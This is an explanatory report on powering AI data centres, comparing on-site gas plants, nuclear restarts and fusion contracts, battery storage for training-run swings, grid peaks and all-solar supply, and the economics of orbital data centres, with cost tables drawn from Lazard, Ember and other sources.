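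Costs also differ between countries. TaiyangNews' *Battery Storage Project Costs In 2025 Dropped To Record Lows Since 2009* cites worldwide estimates by the research firm BloombergNEF of $102 for combined-cycle gas in 2025, the highest on record, and an average of $57 for solar with storage. In Lazard's US figures, gas is cheaper, averaging $90 compared with $109 for solar with storage.

### Plants that run and plants on paper

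Thomas counted 59 US data centres in mid-2026 that planned to generate their own power, totalling about 90 gigawatts of capacity. Only about 2 gigawatts were running, at four projects, including 1,498 megawatts from xAI's turbines near Memphis. Another 1.2 percent of the 90 gigawatts was under construction, and 36 percent had permits. The remaining 60 percent existed only as announcements or early plans.

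Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, reported in October that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. That puts nearly 4 gigawatts in operation, more than the 2.8 to 3.2 gigawatts he had expected by the end of the year, and a little over 4 gigawatts under construction. Announced capacity had passed 100 gigawatts, still about 25 times the capacity in operation.

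Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) put on-site gas power under construction at 7.5 gigawatts in March, several times what Thomas found in June. BloombergNEF relied on permits, news reports and company announcements, while Thomas also checked satellite images for signs of building. Because of that check, his lower figure is safer for estimating how much power will arrive soon.

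Permitting has delayed several projects. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline meant to feed a 2.45-gigawatt plant for OpenAI and Oracle. In New Jersey, Nebius struggled to get an air permit for a 400-megawatt gas plant that it needed for seven of the nine batches of computing it had sold to Microsoft. Thomas expects 13 gigawatts of on-site power by the end of 2027 if every project with a signed tenant stays on schedule, and perhaps only 5 gigawatts if many are delayed.

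Forecasts for later years differ even more. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues predict in *US Grid Constraints* (2026) that on-site generation will power well over half of new US data centres from 2028. They argue that developers got around the turbine shortage far more easily than many had feared. Goldman Sachs expected on-site generation to meet a quarter to a third of additional demand through 2030, according to CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026). The growth since June fits the higher forecast better, but it started from a very small base and came largely from equipment that developers could install quickly.

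Hürriyet Daily News' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* gives a conservative estimate that 97 gigawatts of these plants, if built, would emit more than 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, as much as 46 million petrol cars.

Technology companies have signed contracts with nuclear reactors that already run, with closed reactors due to restart and with developers of new designs, according to S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report*. A contract with a running reactor may keep it open for longer but adds no electricity to the grid. Restarting a closed reactor does add supply. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner planned to reopen in 2027, and Google has agreed to buy most of the output of one in Iowa planned to reopen in 2029. These two restarts and a third in Michigan, which sells its power to ordinary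 utilities, are the only ones announced in the US so far, and together they would add a little over 2 gigawatts.

The first microreactor in a US government pilot programme reached criticality, the point at which its chain reaction sustains itself, in June 2026, according to the Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update* (2026). A reactor can reach criticality while producing hardly any heat, and long before it supplies a customer with electricity.

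Fusion is further away. In 2022 a US government laboratory obtained 3.15 megajoules from a fuel pellet by firing 2.05 megajoules of laser light at it, but the lasers took about 300 megajoules from the grid. A laser fusion plant would have to produce more energy than it uses and repeat the shot many times a minute. Other designs instead use magnets to hold a hot plasma steady. Microsoft has contracted to buy fusion power from the start-up Helion from 2028, and Google has a contract with Commonwealth Fusion Systems for power from a plant planned for the early 2030s. These contracts show that buyers are willing, but not that the plants will work on time.

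### Smoothing the power of a training run

Data centres use energy storage for three purposes, which require very different amounts of it. The shortest-term use is to smooth out power swings that last less than a second. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs calculate simultaneously and then wait while they exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. Generators cannot adjust their output that quickly, and regular swings can strain their shafts.

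A 100-megawatt site that alternates every half second between full power and 30 percent draws 65 megawatts on average. If the grid supplies that average steadily, storage has to add 35 megawatts for half a second and then absorb 35 megawatts for the next half second. Each half-second transfer is 35 × 0.5 = 17.5 megajoules, or about 5 kilowatt-hours, less than a tenth of what an electric car's battery holds. But the storage has to deliver that energy at 35 megawatts and repeat the cycle tens of thousands of times a day. Capacitors suit the job because they charge and discharge quickly with little wear.

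Batteries handle longer changes in power. If the training run crashes and the site's draw drops by 70 megawatts, the grid operator may want the drop spread over five minutes. The batteries then have to absorb about 3 megawatt-hours. Without storage, the data centre's operator can keep the power steady by making idle GPUs do useless arithmetic, but that wastes energy.

### Connecting sooner by using less at peaks

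Batteries that last for hours can help a data centre draw less power from the grid during the few hours when demand is highest. A data centre that promises to do this may not have to wait for new lines or power plants, because much of the grid's existing capacity is idle the rest of the time.

The best-known estimate of how much this could help comes from *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study of 22 grid regions that serve 95 percent of US peak demand. The study calculated how much constant new demand each region could add before its total hourly demand exceeded the peak that planners had already prepared for, if the new users gave up a small share of their electricity.

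In a simplified example, a grid can serve 100 gigawatts, and existing demand exceeds 90 gigawatts in only a few hours a year. A new 10-gigawatt load can run in full the rest of the time, but it has to fall to 7 gigawatts when existing demand reaches 93.

The national results are below. The hours per year come from Utility Dive's account of the study.

| New demand | Share of its electricity given up | Hours a year with some reduction | Average length of a reduction |
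|---|---|---|---|
| 76 GW | 0.25% | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 98 GW | 0.5% | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 126 GW | 1.0% | 366 | 2.5 hours |

A quarter of a percent of a year is 22 hours, but the reductions are spread over 85 hours because most are partial. On average, the new users cut their power use by about a quarter during those hours, and at least half of the new load keeps running in nearly 90 percent of them. PJM has the most room for new load at the middle setting, with 18 gigawatts, followed by the Midwest's MISO region with 15 and Texas with 10.

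All three totals exceed the 50 gigawatts that EPRI expects US AI to need by 2030, but Norris and colleagues say the US will still need new power plants and transmission lines. They did not account for transmission limits, which may prevent a region's spare generation from reaching a particular site, or for the time power plants take to start and change their output.

Evolved Energy Research's *What Data Center Flexibility Really Costs* adds the objection that flexibility gets more expensive as more data centres rely on it, because each one that uses spare grid capacity in quiet hours leaves less for the next. In the firm's model of California, the first sites can cover the rare peaks with cheap emergency diesel generators. As more sites join, they have to cut their grid use for longer and more often, which requires more expensive equipment. Where rules forbid on-site generators, operators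 have to rely on batteries, which are expensive if used only a few days a year.

Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility* reports that some critics also worry that using more power when demand is low will raise emissions, because existing gas and coal plants would run more. Duke researchers replied in part with a follow-up study. The announcement by the Nicholas Institute (2026), the Duke centre behind both studies, lists lower emissions, cost savings and fewer power plants left unused later among the potential benefits. The researchers describe their scenarios as stylised, so the question remains open. Norris has since taken a job in energy policy at Google, which stands to gain from faster grid connections.

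A battery that could replace 100 megawatts of grid power for four hours would outlast an average reduction. At Lazard's price of $270 to $365 per kilowatt-hour, it would cost $108 million to $146 million. By Thomas's estimate, the site would earn that much revenue in one to two months, so the battery is worth buying if it shortens the wait by as little as three months.

Pausing some of the work can be cheaper still. The GPUs and everything around them cost about $500 million a year at a site of this size, so giving up half a percent of their output wastes about $2.5 million a year, compared with $12 million to $18 million a year for owning the battery. An operator that trains models can accept the pauses or move work to another region, but one that has promised customers instant answers may need the battery.

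### Supplying 100 megawatts from sunlight

The third use of storage is to save solar or wind power for nights and for calm or cloudy spells. This requires storing far more energy than the other two uses, for example at a site that runs entirely on its own solar panels.

The size of the system comes from *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025), a study by the energy research group Ember. On an average day in Las Vegas, 5 kilowatts of fixed panels and a 17-kilowatt-hour battery supply 1 kilowatt around the clock. With 6 kilowatts of panels, the system delivers full power for about 97 percent of the year. At that ratio, a 100-megawatt site would need 600 megawatts of panels and 1,700 megawatt-hours of batteries, enough storage to run the site for 17 hours. Fewer panels would be needed if they turned to follow the sun.

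The backup has to be able to supply nearly all of the site's power, because a long cloudy spell can empty the batteries. The table uses simple gas turbines and Lazard's 2026 prices.

| Part | Size | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 600 MW | $1,250 to $1,850 per kW | $750 million to $1,110 million |
| Batteries | 1,700 MWh | $270 to $365 per kWh | $459 million to $621 million |
| Backup turbines | 100 MW | $1,100 to $1,650 per kW | $110 million to $165 million |
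| Total | | | $1.3 billion to $1.9 billion |

If the solar panels last 35 years, the turbines 30 and the batteries 20, and the cost of capital is 7.7 percent a year, the system costs $131 million to $200 million a year, including maintenance and fuel. The site uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, so its electricity costs about $150 to $230 per megawatt-hour. The system still needs the turbines, although they run for only about 260 hours a year and burn little gas.

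Compared with electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour, this raises the yearly cost of running a GB200 GPU by 12 to 26 percent. An AI company could afford that if it would otherwise have to wait several years. But on-site gas, at $65 to $83 per megawatt-hour, is much cheaper and needs far less land. The panels, at roughly 2 hectares per megawatt, would cover about 12 square kilometres, and a gigawatt site would need ten times as much.

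Other estimates are lower. Ember calculated $104 per megawatt-hour for Las Vegas without backup, but it used world average prices for solar panels and batteries, which are below US prices. McKinsey's *Solar power from intermittent sunshine to reliable power* puts solar power with 95 percent reliability at about $110 in Texas and $50 in Inner Mongolia. McKinsey attributes most of the difference to batteries and extra panels, which cost less to buy and finance in China.

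Battery prices have risen in the US while falling elsewhere. Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply* (2025) reports that the average worldwide price of a complete system fell by almost a third in 2025, to $117 per kilowatt-hour. Ember adds about $50 for installation and connection, and estimates that shifting a megawatt-hour to another time of day costs $65, according to pv magazine USA's *Analysis finds “anytime electricity” from solar available as battery costs plummet* (2025). Lazard's average for a four-hour US system rose by more than a third in 2026, to $251 per megawatt-hour, but this also includes about $60 for the electricity that charges the battery. Lazard attributes the increase to tariffs that cut off cheap Chinese cells. At the worldwide installed price of $167 per kilowatt-hour, the 100-megawatt example would cost $130 to $190 per megawatt-hour.

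Location matters as much as price. Carbon Brief's *How solar panels and batteries can now run close to 24/365* shows Ember's results for 12 cities, based on weather from 2005 to 2023. The same system reaches 99 percent in Muscat but only 62 percent in Birmingham, England. Backup in Birmingham would have to run for more than 3,300 hours a year, mostly in winter, effectively making it a main power source.

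More batteries are a poor way to close the last gap. For the 100-megawatt site, the four storage jobs compare as follows.

| Job | Energy stored | Cost at Lazard's battery prices |
|---|---|---|
| Half-second swings in training | about 0.005 MWh | Set by power, not energy |
| Four hours at a grid peak | 400 MWh | $108 million to $146 million |
| Seventeen hours of darkness | 1,700 MWh | $459 million to $621 million |
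| Three cloudy days | 7,200 MWh | $1.9 billion to $2.6 billion |

A battery large enough to cover three cloudy days costs more than the rest of the solar plant, and most of its capacity would stay charged but unused for nearly the whole year. Gas turbines can cover the same gap for less than a tenth of the price. Several companies are developing batteries for these long gaps from cheap materials such as iron, because low storage cost matters more than efficiency when a battery is seldom used.

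### Data centres in orbit

A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit, which passes over the boundary between day and night on Earth, keeps its solar panels in sunlight almost all year. It needs hardly any energy storage, no grid connection and no approval from neighbours. But rockets have to lift every kilogram, and with no air or water to carry heat away, the satellite must radiate all of its heat as infrared.

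The power that a surface radiates depends on its temperature:

watts per square metre = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴

Emissivity measures how well the surface radiates, from 0 to 1, and T is the absolute temperature. At an emissivity of 0.9, a surface at 35 degrees Celsius (308 kelvin) radiates 460 watts per square metre. At 80 degrees it radiates 794, so a hotter radiator can be smaller.

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) compares four designs. In the design it proposes, each panel has solar cells on the front, a chip in the middle and a radiator on the back. The other three use separate radiators that radiate from both sides. The areas below also allow for heat that the radiators absorb from the Earth.

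| Design | Radiator temperature | Radiator panel per kW of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Combined panel, one radiating side | 35 °C | 2.9 m² |
| Separate radiator, two sides | 45 °C | 1.0 m² |
| Separate radiator, two sides | 60 °C | 0.8 m² |
| Separate radiator, two sides | 80 °C | 0.7 m² |

The combined panel is larger because only one side radiates and some heat leaks through from the solar cells. But the solar cells and the radiator share one structure, and the chips stay near 40 degrees. Gaalema and colleagues extrapolated from Nvidia's published data on Rubin to estimate that a chip cooled by a 60-degree radiator would use about a third more energy per token than one on their panel. An increase is plausible because transistors leak more current when hot, but nobody has measured the effect for Rubin.

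The proposed satellite would be about 2.2 kilometres long, weigh 150 tonnes and supply 16 megawatts of computing, or 9 kilograms per kilowatt. Six or seven of them would match a site with 100 megawatts of computing power, and each would fill one launch of a planned version of SpaceX's Starship. Hardware in space today weighs much more per kilowatt. The newest solar arrays on the International Space Station produce about 62 watts per kilogram, or 16 kilograms per kilowatt, before adding radiators or chips. The design also depends on custom versions of almost every component.

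At an illustrative launch price of $2,000 per kilogram, putting 100 megawatts into orbit would cost $1.8 billion, about as much as the solar plant on the ground. The solar cells would add $500 million to $1.5 billion at the future prices Gaalema and colleagues expect. If launches became ten times cheaper, they would cost $180 million, and whether orbit or the ground was cheaper would depend on the price of the satellite itself.

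Free sunlight would save an orbital data centre little money. Electricity, buildings, cooling systems and land together make up about a quarter of a GPU's yearly cost on Earth, and a satellite would need substitutes for all of them. A chip that failed in orbit would also probably stay broken. The strongest reason to put data centres in orbit is to avoid queues and permits, but this helps only if companies can build and launch satellites faster than they can build power plants. The satellites would still need the same chips, and Gaalema and colleagues expect that silicon production may become the next limit.

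Slow communication would limit what the chips could do in orbit. Neighbouring panels in the design exchange 0.1 terabytes per second, a thirtieth of what a Rubin GPU exchanges within its rack. Google, which has proposed a cluster of 81 satellites linked by lasers, has demonstrated 0.2 terabytes per second between two transceivers on a laboratory bench. Gaalema and colleagues therefore propose running trained models in orbit and leaving training on Earth. An industry survey that they cite recommends the opposite, on the grounds that training can use continuous sunlight and is not hindered by the delay in reaching the ground. Gaalema and colleagues' position seems stronger, because training depends heavily on fast links.

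The AI hardware flown so far has been tiny by comparison. In May 2025 a Chinese company launched 12 computing satellites. In November the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite of about 60 kilograms with a single H100, which later ran a small language model in orbit. Starcloud's test showed that a data-centre GPU can work in space. A 700-watt chip needs less than a square metre of two-sided radiator, but 100 megawatts would need about 100,000 square metres.
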